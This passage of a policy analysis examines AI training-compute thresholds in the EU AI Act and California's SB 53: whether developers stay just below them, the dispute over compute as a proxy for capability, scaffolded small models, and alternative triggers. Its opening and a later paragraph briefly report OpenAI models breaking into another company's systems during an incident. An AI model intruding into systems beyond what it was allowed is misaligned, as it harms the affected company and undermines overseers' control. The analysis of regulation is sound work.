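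The compute threshold may have been an additional reason. All four categories require a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations, but OpenAI has not published the training compute of the two models. McCandlish's explanation holds only if they were below the threshold. Constantin reports that OpenAI asked California to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require monitoring for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. This proposal suggests a different problem, because it would broaden the definition of an incident without changing the compute threshold. If the two models were below 10^26 operations, OpenAI's amendment would not have covered them either.

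By contrast, Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, explains that the incident was reportable under the EU's rules and that OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office. Herbosch also warns that future incidents may not be reportable. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that reporting laws cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would address gaps unrelated to model size.

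None of this indicates that OpenAI arranged its training to avoid SB 53. It had opposed the law, but after the incident it told the public and European officials about it, then asked for broader duties. That request does not prove good motives, because a large company can benefit from rules that smaller rivals find harder to meet. The incident shows that a powerful system can fall outside a law without its developer planning it, because of how legislators defined the harm.

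### Efficiency as an innocent explanation

Developers have a strong price incentive to make small models, regardless of the law. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering a question from a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall.

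These are costs of using models, not of training them. They also fall when chips get cheaper and the software for running models improves, so they don't measure how quickly the training compute needed for a given ability has fallen. They do reflect how hard developers compete on price. A company that sold a large, expensive model for a task a small one could do would soon lose customers.

Estimates of how fast training efficiency improves vary widely. If efficiency doubles every nine months, then after about 14 months a developer could use 10^26 FLOP to match a model trained with 3 × 10^26. A LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests that the compute needed to match an existing ability may fall 60-fold a year, which would shorten that to about three months. A critic in the discussion objected that the post's results cover a very wide range and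 depend heavily on choices that shouldn't matter much.

Newer evidence concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), the evaluation organisation METR used figures that OpenAI published for its own models to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest that the decline should have slowed.

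Better methods or data must explain much of that acceleration, because compute alone could hardly produce it. Suppose a developer's training compute had been growing fourfold a year. If loss falls as a fixed power of compute, compute would have to grow 4^7-fold, or about 16,000-fold, each year to make loss fall seven times as fast. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so the size of the acceleration may not apply to other kinds of text.

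Anthropic's chief science officer published a similar record for the company on the day of McCandlish's statement, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The curves therefore leave out the later training that gave models such as Composer 2.5 much of their ability. Efficiency may have improved in that stage as well, but pretraining loss doesn't measure that improvement.

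As training becomes more efficient, capable models below a threshold are unsurprising, but rising efficiency does not show what any particular developer intended. A developer can use a better algorithm to train a stronger model with the same compute, or an equally capable model with less. Efficiency would not adequately explain why a developer repeatedly stopped just below a legal threshold while its budget grew and further training would still have helped.

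### Looking for models just below the line

The most direct evidence of intent would be an internal document, such as a plan to end a training run at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP to avoid the duties, or to publish synthetic data to exclude it from the European count. Outsiders rarely see such documents. An employee who revealed one might have no protection under SB 53. The law protects some employees who report serious risks or violations, but keeping a model below the threshold is lawful, and a company that always did so would not be a frontier developer.

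Economists have a way to detect avoidance without internal documents. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen used it in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) to study data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. Many French labour regulations apply to firms with 50 or more employees.

Without special rules, the number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases. The researchers instead found more firms than expected just below 50 employees and fewer just above, a pattern economists call bunching. Some firms had evidently stayed small to avoid the regulations. By comparing the actual distribution with a smooth one, the researchers estimated that the regulations were equivalent in cost to a 2.3% tax on labour.

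Bunching shows that many firms respond to a threshold, but it doesn't prove why any particular firm has 49 employees. Firms could also create it by misreporting their size. A similar problem would arise with AI models, because the European Commission accepts training-compute estimates with an error of up to 30%. A developer might choose the most favourable estimate without changing its training run.

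To apply the test to AI, a researcher would count models by training compute and look for an excess just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. If developers stay below a threshold on purpose, the excess should appear after lawmakers announced the threshold, be larger among the developers the rule would affect most, and be absent at similar values that have no legal meaning, such as 3 × 10^25.

Public data are not good enough to show whether developers stay below thresholds on purpose, especially at the American threshold of 10^26 operations. In October 2025, outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A chart of Epoch AI's estimates in *Landmark laws for AI transparency* labels just six frontier models. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, by contrast, had data on thousands of French firms and could distinguish firms with 49 employees from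 those with 50.

Measurement error would hide bunching even in a somewhat larger sample. Suppose ten developers all deliberately stopped at 9 × 10^25, just below a threshold of 10^26, and outside estimates were typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction. On average, the estimates would place between five and six of the models below the threshold. If the models were instead spread evenly on both sides, about five would fall below it, so the two cases would look almost identical.

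An error of that size is realistic. The two accepted methods of estimating Llama 3.3's compute give results that differ by nearly a factor of two. The LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov recalled guessing 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models. After McCandlish's statement, he concluded that some of them were probably below 10^26. If so, his original guess was more than three times the actual figure for those models.

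More models are near the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the known examples show no obvious bunching just below it. Epoch AI's estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 run from 4.2 × 10^24 to 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer trying to use as much compute as possible without crossing the threshold would probably go further. Even if it allowed for a 30% error, it could aim for about 7.7 × 10^24. Three of these models come from Chinese companies, and American export controls restrict their access to advanced chips, which is another plausible reason for modest training runs. Four prominent models are not a representative sample, so other developers may still be staying below the threshold on purpose.

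The EU's AI Office could run a much better test because it can request the technical documentation for general-purpose models, which must include the computational resources used in training under Annex XI of the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines normally apply this documentation duty from 10^23 FLOP, so the records should cover models on both sides of the 10^25 line. The Office could compare developers' own figures with chip-hour records and look for an unusual concentration of models just under the line. Free and open-source models below the systemic-risk class are exempt, which would leave a large gap in the data.

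## The dispute over training compute as a measure of capability

A compute threshold works poorly if training compute is a bad guide to what models can do, even when no developer tries to avoid the threshold. Critics argued this in 2024, when the European and American thresholds were new. Defenders accepted many of their points but said the thresholds have a more modest purpose than the critics assumed.

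### A crude proxy

The most detailed criticism is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argues that the link between compute and risk changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. On a public leaderboard of open-weight models, the best scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

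These comparisons use model size, which is only one factor in the training compute that legal thresholds measure. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about the same as training a model with 180 billion parameters on about 670 billion tokens. When a small model outperforms a larger one after training on far more text, the result is weaker evidence about compute than the difference in size suggests.

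It is harder to answer Hooker's point that scaling laws forecast how well a model will predict text, whereas a regulator needs to know when the model will be able to do something dangerous. Code generation has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but progress in other abilities has been much more erratic, and researchers often fit scaling curves to fewer than 100 models. Hooker found no policy that explained its choice of 10^25 or 10^26 as the threshold.

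The essay also objects that the count leaves out retrieval, tools, repeated sampling and long inputs. For example, a user could give sensitive biological data to a model that accepts two million tokens at once, without adding to its training compute. The count also doesn't show whether a model has had safety training, so two models with the same total fall on the same side of the threshold even if only one has been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

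Heim and Koessler answered Hooker directly in the August 2024 version of their paper. They agree that training compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute is only loosely correlated with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. For example, if each of these three correlations were 0.8 and their errors were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

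They conclude that regulators should use compute to choose which models to study and use the results to decide what precautions to require. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise says that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler compare the threshold to a screening step at the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and does a full risk assessment only if it does.

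Heim and Koessler would also exclude later improvements, including fine-tuning, from the compute count. They would set the threshold according to what finished systems such as ChatGPT can do, perhaps with a safety margin of about an order of magnitude for future techniques. Both sides therefore accept that scaffolds matter, but they disagree about whether a margin can account for them.

The argument that a compute threshold is only an initial filter fits the EU's law better than the American ones. A European provider can try to show that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class, whereas in California a model trained with more than 10^26 operations remains a frontier model even if it proves harmless. But Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the EU's duties to reduce risks and secure the model may appear to go beyond what a filter should trigger.

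### Fitting under the line

The legal scholar Wachter (2024) calls compute an "unworkable" proxy for danger or capability. Wachter argues that the EU's threshold encourages developers to optimise models to fit under it without making them less dangerous, and asks whether a small model distilled from a large one would count as posing systemic risk. The Commission's later guidelines exclude the large model's compute from the count but leave the status of a company's own distilled models unclear.

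Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which draws on Hooker's essay, gives an example of how a developer could have gamed President Biden's revoked order. The order set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. A developer could have moved its model to the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher, by keeping such data just under half of the training set.

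Heim and Koessler reply that compute is harder to game than a test score. A developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping the ability the test was meant to measure. But a developer that cuts training compute without changing its methods generally gets a worse model.

That reply depends on the developer's methods staying the same. A developer may recover some of the lost ability by adding a scaffold or distilling a stronger model. But Wachter and Cohere describe an incentive rather than observed conduct, and the few public estimates of training compute near 10^25 FLOP don't obviously cluster just below that threshold.

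Wachter also points out that bias, misinformation and privacy problems occur in models of every size. Heim and Koessler agree, and would address many of these problems through rules for all general-purpose models or for particular uses, such as hiring. This does not fully answer the objection, because the AI Act's preamble lists harmful bias and discrimination among the systemic risks. If lawmakers meant to cover those risks, a compute threshold is a poor way to select which models to regulate, though it is easier to defend for cyberattacks and weapons.

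### A cost that developers already cut

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that the threshold would lose its meaning even if nobody tried to avoid it. He compared it with Dodd-Frank, the American banking law that applies stricter rules to larger banks. Banks generally want to grow, so few would shrink just to escape those rules. AI developers, however, already want to spend less on compute, and a compute threshold gives them another reason to do so.

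Ball saw problems with both raising the threshold and leaving it unchanged. If regulators keep raising it, they will cover only the largest companies, while smaller developers soon build equally capable models with less compute. If they leave it unchanged, much of the industry will come under the rules as computing gets cheaper.

Heim and Koessler propose revising the threshold, but they recognise much the same dilemma. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a given ability takes less compute, but also a reason to raise it, because more start-ups and universities can build models of that ability and would have to comply. Falling chip prices add to the case for raising it. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $7 million training run in their 2024 example would cost about $3.5 million by late 2026.

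*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10^26. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more unremarkable models over time while missing a growing number of capable models trained with less compute.

Revision has been slow. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's success had led EU policymakers to consider changing the threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold. The Commission had still not committed to an update.

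### Why not measure something else?

Compute has practical advantages over the alternatives. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, which Matteo Pistillo co-wrote, emphasises that developers can estimate compute before training and outsiders can check it afterwards, using the chip-hours that cloud companies record for billing. Capability tests have no standard method, so two competent teams could test the same model and disagree about whether it crosses a legal threshold. It is also much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one.

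In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024), Ball suggests that a developer could evade outside checks too, by splitting a training run among several data centres. If four centres each handled 2.5 × 10^25 operations, none would reach a 10^26 threshold for customer checks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from autumn 2024, argues that this is unlikely because few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and also lie to the government, with a good chance of getting caught.

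A developer that relies on a scaffold has no reason to misreport its training compute, and the cloud company's records will confirm the figure it gives. Those records are evidence of how many operations were used in training, but they don't measure what the finished product can do.

The Transformer essay argues that compute tracks performance better than user numbers, "demonstrated impact" or money spent on the model. Regulators can observe the first two alternatives only after release, which is too late if a model is dangerous from the start. The claim about money is less convincing. The essay gives no data for it, and Heim and Koessler treat training cost as roughly proportional to compute, so at a given date the two should rank models similarly. Revenue, which the American state laws use alongside compute, is a better measure of a company's resources than of its model's capability.

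The essay also argues that replacing thresholds with dangerous-capability tests for every new model would be expensive. Developers would have to run thousands of tests on models that almost certainly pose no large-scale risk, and large companies could pay for the tests more easily than start-ups could.

### Models caught and missed

Evaluators waste resources when a filter selects a harmless model for study, but if it misses a dangerous one, the tests that might have revealed the danger may never happen. The case for using a compute threshold as a filter therefore depends on how many dangerous models fall below it.

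In a small comparison of five models, based on Epoch AI's compute estimates and capability index, three scored higher than GPT-4 despite taking less compute to train. GPT-4 (index score 126) and GPT-5 (150) took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, while gpt-oss-120b (141), DeepSeek-V3.2 (146) and Kimi K2.5 (148) took between 4.2 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24.

Suppose a regulator wants to study every model above a chosen score. The result depends heavily on the score.

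| Models to study | Caught at 10^25 | Missed at 10^25 | Caught needlessly at 10^25 | Caught at 10^26 | Missed at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 or more | GPT-4, GPT-5 | gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 | none | none | all five |
| 145 or more | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 | GPT-4 | none | DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5 |
| 150 or more | GPT-5 | none | GPT-4 | none | GPT-5 |

The European threshold works well for a regulator interested only in models as capable as GPT-5, because it identifies the right model and leads to one unnecessary study. But it misses three of the five if the regulator is worried about anything as capable as GPT-4. The Commission could still designate those three under the AI Act's capability test, but the American state laws have no similar provision.

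The table can't be used to estimate an error rate, because its five models were chosen because their figures were available. None of them exceeds 10^26, so the table also can't show which models that threshold catches. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. It would have to be more than six times too high for the model to fall below the European threshold, but only a third too low for the model to exceed the American one. Sam McCandlish has said that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less compute than 10^26, which is better evidence that the threshold misses capable models.

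### Adding a scaffold

A scaffold can move a model up the table's scale of ability without moving it across a training-compute threshold. Heim and Koessler doubted in 2024 that such improvements would let a model "leapfrog" others trained with orders of magnitude more compute. They noted that some techniques work better on larger models, which would keep those models ahead. This is a good defence of compute thresholds if the regulator wants to find the most capable models, but a much weaker one if the regulator fears a particular harm, because a small model with a scaffold may become able to cause that harm even while larger models remain more capable.

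Their safety margin addresses this problem, and its adequacy is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a regulator decides that models trained with 10^26 FLOP are dangerous without further improvements. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* puts the gains from techniques applied after training at 5 to 30 times the training compute. To allow for them, the regulator would divide 10^26 by the expected gain:

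| Expected gain | Adjusted threshold (FLOP) | Models caught, of the three missed at 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 2 × 10^25 | none |
| 10 times | 10^25 | none |
| 30 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | all three |

Lowering the 10^26 FLOP threshold by the tenfold margin that Heim and Koessler suggest gives the existing European threshold of 10^25, which covers none of the three models. A thirtyfold margin would cover all three, but also many more models that need no study. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that even the move from 10^26 to 10^25 would add 84 models by the end of 2028.

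More efficient training also uses up the margin. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every nine months, a tenfold margin lasts about two and a half years. If it falls 60-fold a year, as *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests, the margin lasts about seven months. The faster estimate is shaky. In defending it, its author left out one influential model and still found a decline of 3.5 orders of magnitude a year, or about 3,000-fold, for one band of ability. This counters the objection that a single model drives the result, but it also shows how widely the estimates vary.

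Counting inference compute as well would reduce the need for a margin. But Toby Ord points out, in Forethought's version of his essay, that the total would then depend on how people use a model as well as how its developer trained it. Nobody could know that total before training, so the filter would lose one of its main advantages.

### What has changed since 2024

Few participants have reversed their position, though Ball's tone softened within months. In the spring of 2024, Ball recommended abandoning compute thresholds as a trigger for regulating models, but said they might still be useful for reporting. By autumn, Ball called them a reasonable way to identify the models that the four largest companies would train over the next couple of years. Ball still objected to using them in lasting rules, and OpenAI's o1 had strengthened that objection. Ball thought o1-preview and o1-mini would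 probably have fallen outside California's vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant for the next generation of frontier models.

Pistillo's defence of compute thresholds has become more detailed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes a threshold as difficult to circumvent without losing performance, and discusses circumvention as one limitation among several. In 2025, Pistillo and Villalobos wrote a paper specifically on ways to circumvent a threshold, although they still favoured having one.

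One part of Heim and Koessler's argument is now out of date. They recommended counting only pretraining partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and rarely more than about 14%. Cursor has since said that 85% of the compute for its coding model Composer 2.5 went into later training. If that share refers to operations, counting only pretraining would miss most of the total. The European and American laws also count later training by the same developer, so their rule has held up better on this point.

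Newer critics mostly repeat the 2024 objections. CERRE (2025), a European research centre on regulation, warns that compute may quickly become a poor proxy for capability as distillation, fine-tuning and specialised small models improve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still relies on Hooker and on Pistillo and Villalobos for its account of the problem. Better data on current models would advance the debate more than another list of reasons compute can be a misleading measure.

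### Facts and costs

Some of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could measure: how fast the compute needed for a given ability is falling, how much a scaffold adds on dangerous tasks, and how many dangerous models fall below each threshold. The rest concerns how to weigh a missed model against an unnecessary burden. A simple rule separates the two. Studying a model is worthwhile if:

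p × d × L > e

Here p is the chance that the model is dangerous, d is the chance that studying a dangerous model prevents the harm, L is the size of the harm, and e is the burden of the study. Evidence can narrow estimates of p and d. People who agree on both can still disagree about L and e, especially when the harm includes deaths or the burden includes start-ups that never train a model.

Suppose studying a model costs $1 million and, if the model is dangerous, has an even chance of preventing the harm it would cause. If that harm would be $1 billion, the study is worthwhile when more than one model in 500 is dangerous. If it would be $100 million, the study is worthwhile when more than one in 50 is. A regulator who expected the larger harm would set a much lower threshold than one who expected the smaller harm, even if both had read the same research on scaffolds.

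Critics and defenders of the thresholds also count different burdens. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) predicts that developers above the thresholds would spend a lot of time dealing with government agencies. Cohere worries that safety staff would turn from existing harms, such as bias and misinformation, to hypothetical ones. The Transformer essay argues that having no threshold would be a larger burden, since every developer would then have to pay for tests.

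Ball's 2024 estimate of the harm was based partly on the premise that advanced AI had caused no obvious damage. That premise is weaker now that OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face's systems, as they did in July 2026, although the intrusion apparently caused nothing close to a catastrophe.

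## Rules that would cover scaffolded systems

The fourth premise of the avoidance argument is that no other rule covers a capable product built on a sub-threshold model. This is only partly true in the EU and closer to true in the United States. Companies, researchers and California officials have proposed rules that would cover more of these products. But a wider rule is of little use if developers can't tell whether it applies to them or regulators can't check whether it does.

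California law provides three criteria for comparing the options. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the state's Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". It must consider whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that it will be covered, how simple the test for coverage is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. For scaffolds, it also matters whether the rule would cover a model that falls below the compute threshold but has a strong scaffold.

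The Department's yearly review probably won't solve this problem. The Department can only make recommendations to the Legislature, and section 22757.14 directs it to reserve the term "frontier model" for models at the frontier of AI development. A small model with a good scaffold could be dangerous even if it is well behind the frontier. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation.

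One case shows how the rules differ. A start-up with 30 employees and $5 million in revenue downloads an open-weight model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. It adds a scaffold and sells the result as an agent that looks for security flaws in customers' software. The agent finds flaws well enough that a criminal could misuse it.

### Existing backstops

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this decision, including the model's size and training compute, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. Under the Annex, a model is presumed to have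 a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it.

Because the criteria mention tools, the Commission can consider some of what a scaffold adds. But it would designate the model, so the duties would fall on the original developer, not the start-up. The comparison with the most advanced models is another obstacle, because an agent that can break into an ordinary company's network may still be far less capable than they are. The Commission would then have to rely on the model's impact, which Annex XIII measures mainly by counting users.

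Designation does badly on California's first two tests. A developer can't know before training whether the Commission will act, and the Commission decides by weighing seven criteria instead of checking one number. Outsiders can verify part of the evidence, since anyone can download and test an open-weight model.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to a legal duty to evaluate models with scaffolds. The Code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to draw out a model's full abilities in tests, including by adjusting the scaffold, tools and inference compute. The tests should match the setting in which the developer expects the model to be used and the effort a realistic attacker would make.

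That chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The developer of the start-up's base model has no such duty unless the Commission designates the model. Even then, the developer might know nothing about the start-up's scaffold, because anyone can build on open weights without telling the developer.

Product liability covers the start-up more directly. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, wants to discipline AI companies through liability rather than an approval system. The EU's new strict liability rules, which start on 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless.

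This rule applies regardless of training compute, so the start-up knows in advance that it is covered. But liability takes effect only after someone is harmed. The EU rules compensate individuals, so a company whose network the agent damaged would need another legal basis for its claim. A firm with $5 million in revenue also couldn't pay for a disaster that cost $1 billion, which weakens its incentive to prevent one.

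American federal policy offers less. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes a nonbinding accord between the administration and frontier laboratories, with an end-of-December deadline for hiring outside safety auditors. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that in October the administration had not yet published its framework for AI models, and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. Neither arrangement clearly covers a start-up that has trained no frontier model. Ordinary laws on hacking, contracts and negligence still apply to the start-up, but they don't require anyone to test an agent for dangerous abilities before release.

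### A lower threshold for large developers

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. The rules would apply only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would also have to publish the results and give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models.

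Anthropic later took a draft bill to Congress. A spokesperson said the bill represents the June proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). In an October post, Sacks objected that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). At the end of November, he added that the leading models take about 10^27 FLOP to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports the further argument that large laboratories would gain a competitive advantage because they could absorb the costs more easily than small firms.

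The proposal combines a compute threshold with a company-size test, which excludes a start-up with $5 million in revenue and ordinary research spending, however much compute it uses. The objection would be strong if the proposal used compute alone, because many start-ups could afford a 10^25 run, which probably costs a few million dollars now. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes the combined test as capturing a small number of companies. Sacks does not address the company-size test in his reported remarks.

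The hundredfold gap is also doubtful. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as Sam McCandlish said, their training compute was less than ten times the proposed threshold.

Sacks's argument about the longer term is stronger. The $500 million figure would rise only with inflation, while AI revenue is growing much faster, so more companies would pass it each year. A successful coding-tool company that further trains someone else's open-weight model could be covered without having trained a large model from scratch. Anthropic suggests that a government agency review the criteria at least annually, and those reviews could correct this problem or make it worse.

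Safety advocates criticized the draft as too weak. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that critics said this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic agreed to revise the bill.

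The proposal does well on California's three tests, because a developer can estimate its compute and knows its revenue, and accounts and chip records can confirm both. It does not cover the start-up's base model, whose training compute is half the new threshold. A threshold of 4 × 10^24 would cover that model, but it would stop covering equally capable ones once more efficient training let developers build them with less compute.

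The framework would partly close the gap for large companies. Anthropic recommends that a covered developer publish a risk report at least every six months on all the models it serves to outside users, including those below 10^25. The wording is less clear about open-weight models that the company has released but does not run for customers.

### Adjusting the count

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend raising a model's counted training compute if it benefited from compute-saving techniques, rather than lowering the threshold. Regulators would allow for a saving of up to about tenfold when a developer distilled or otherwise reused an earlier model, and of 20% to 76% when it expanded a smaller one. They would also consider inference compute. For American law, Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting fine-tuning compute once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute.

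The table applies these adjustments one at a time to the start-up's base model. The expansion adjustment divides the count by the share of compute that remains after the saving. A 76% saving leaves 24%, so the adjusted count is 5 × 10^24 ÷ 0.24.

| Adjustment | Multiplier | Adjusted count (FLOP) | Against 10^25 | Against 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 × 10^24 | below | below |
| Expansion, 20% saving | 1.25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | below | below |
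| Expansion, 76% saving | 4.2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | above | below |
| Distillation, full tenfold saving | 10 | 5 × 10^25 | above | below |
| Extra inference that replaces two orders of magnitude of training | 100 | 5 × 10^26 | above | above |

If the base model is distilled, adjusting its training compute for any saving above 50% would give its developer systemic-risk duties in the EU. But a flat adjustment that multiplied compute by ten would also put any distilled model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP over the European threshold, even if distillation had helped it very little.

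A developer knows before training whether it plans to distil or expand a model, so these two adjustments pass the first test. They are harder to verify, because billing records don't show where the training data came from. The law would also need to set a minimum share of teacher-generated text, because ordinary web pages now contain so much AI output that almost every new model learns from some of it.

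Inference causes a deeper problem because the original developer and the start-up control different parts of the compute total. The developer finished training before the start-up existed, and the start-up decides how long its agent may run. If the developer must count all the compute that users might add, the total for an open-weight model has no upper limit, and any such model could cross the threshold. If the start-up must count the original training plus its own inference, it becomes responsible for compute that was mostly used by someone else, and the total may change whenever it adjusts its settings.

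None of these adjustments measures the scaffold itself, but a regulator could add a multiplier for it. If a scaffold improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, the start-up's model would be counted at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. However, no single multiplier would be right for every task.

### Triggering duties by tested capability

A rule could ignore training compute and apply to any model or system that passes a set level on a test. An early version of California's vetoed SB 1047 contained part of this idea. Pistillo and Villalobos explain that the May 2024 text also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. That would have fixed the required capability at the 2024 level, so a smaller model could have come under the law as training methods improved.

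The clause would have given developers no example for comparison, because no known model had exceeded 10^26 training operations by the end of 2024. The final bill dropped it. Newsom vetoed that bill, and in his veto message he framed the main question as whether to regulate by cost and computation or by a system's actual risks.

A capability trigger is the most direct way to cover a sub-threshold model with a strong scaffold, provided that evaluators assess the two together. It fails the first test, because nobody can measure a model that doesn't exist yet. It also isn't simple, because scores depend on the scaffold. GPT-5.4 solved 51.3% of the tasks on CORE-Bench in one scaffold and 94.9% in another, so if the legal threshold were 60%, the model would be covered in one scaffold but not the other. Lawmakers would have to specify the scaffold, tools, token budget and number of attempts, and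 keep those rules up to date.

Outsiders could verify the result fairly well for an open-weight model by repeating the tests. To verify it for the start-up's product, they would need access to the agent itself, including any private instructions and tools.

The rule would also have to specify who does the testing. The original developer can test its model with good general scaffolds but can't anticipate every product, while the start-up may have no specialist in dangerous capabilities, even though it can test its own agent. It would be reasonable to have the developer test the model with strong public scaffolds, and to have the start-up test again only if its changes substantially raised the score on a cheap screening test. This would spare most small firms an expensive evaluation, though the screening test could miss an ability it wasn't designed to measure.

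California has begun to build the capacity for such testing with SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026. The law sets up a framework for certifying independent verification organisations. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, these organisations can judge whether a system or model goes beyond minimum compliance. The law therefore provides qualified assessors for complete systems but doesn't decide which products need an assessment.

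Anthropic's framework does not yet use a capability threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that such a threshold may then make sense.

### Attaching duties to the company

A company's size is easy to determine. In 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* gave examples of a trigger based only on money: annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of about $1 billion a year. A company can predict from its accounts whether it will be covered, and auditors can check the figures, although private companies publish less than listed ones.

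A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists more measures of size, including training compute above 10^26, a market valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development and more than 500 employees working on AI. The initiative also requires frontier capability, so it would not cover a large company with unremarkable AI, but judging capability again raises the difficulties of testing.

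The reach of this trigger depends on which models the duties cover once a company qualifies. If they cover all its models, the company can no longer avoid them by training a smaller one. In the start-up case, whether anyone has to assess the base model then depends on who trained it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took almost as much compute to train as the model in the example, and a company of OpenAI's size would have to assess it. A small laboratory that released an equally capable model would have no duties, and neither would the start-up.

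California legislators accepted that gap on purpose. According to the California State Assembly, a committee added a revenue test to SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. Any rule that covers the start-up in the example would remove some of that protection. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

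### Covering models combined with other software

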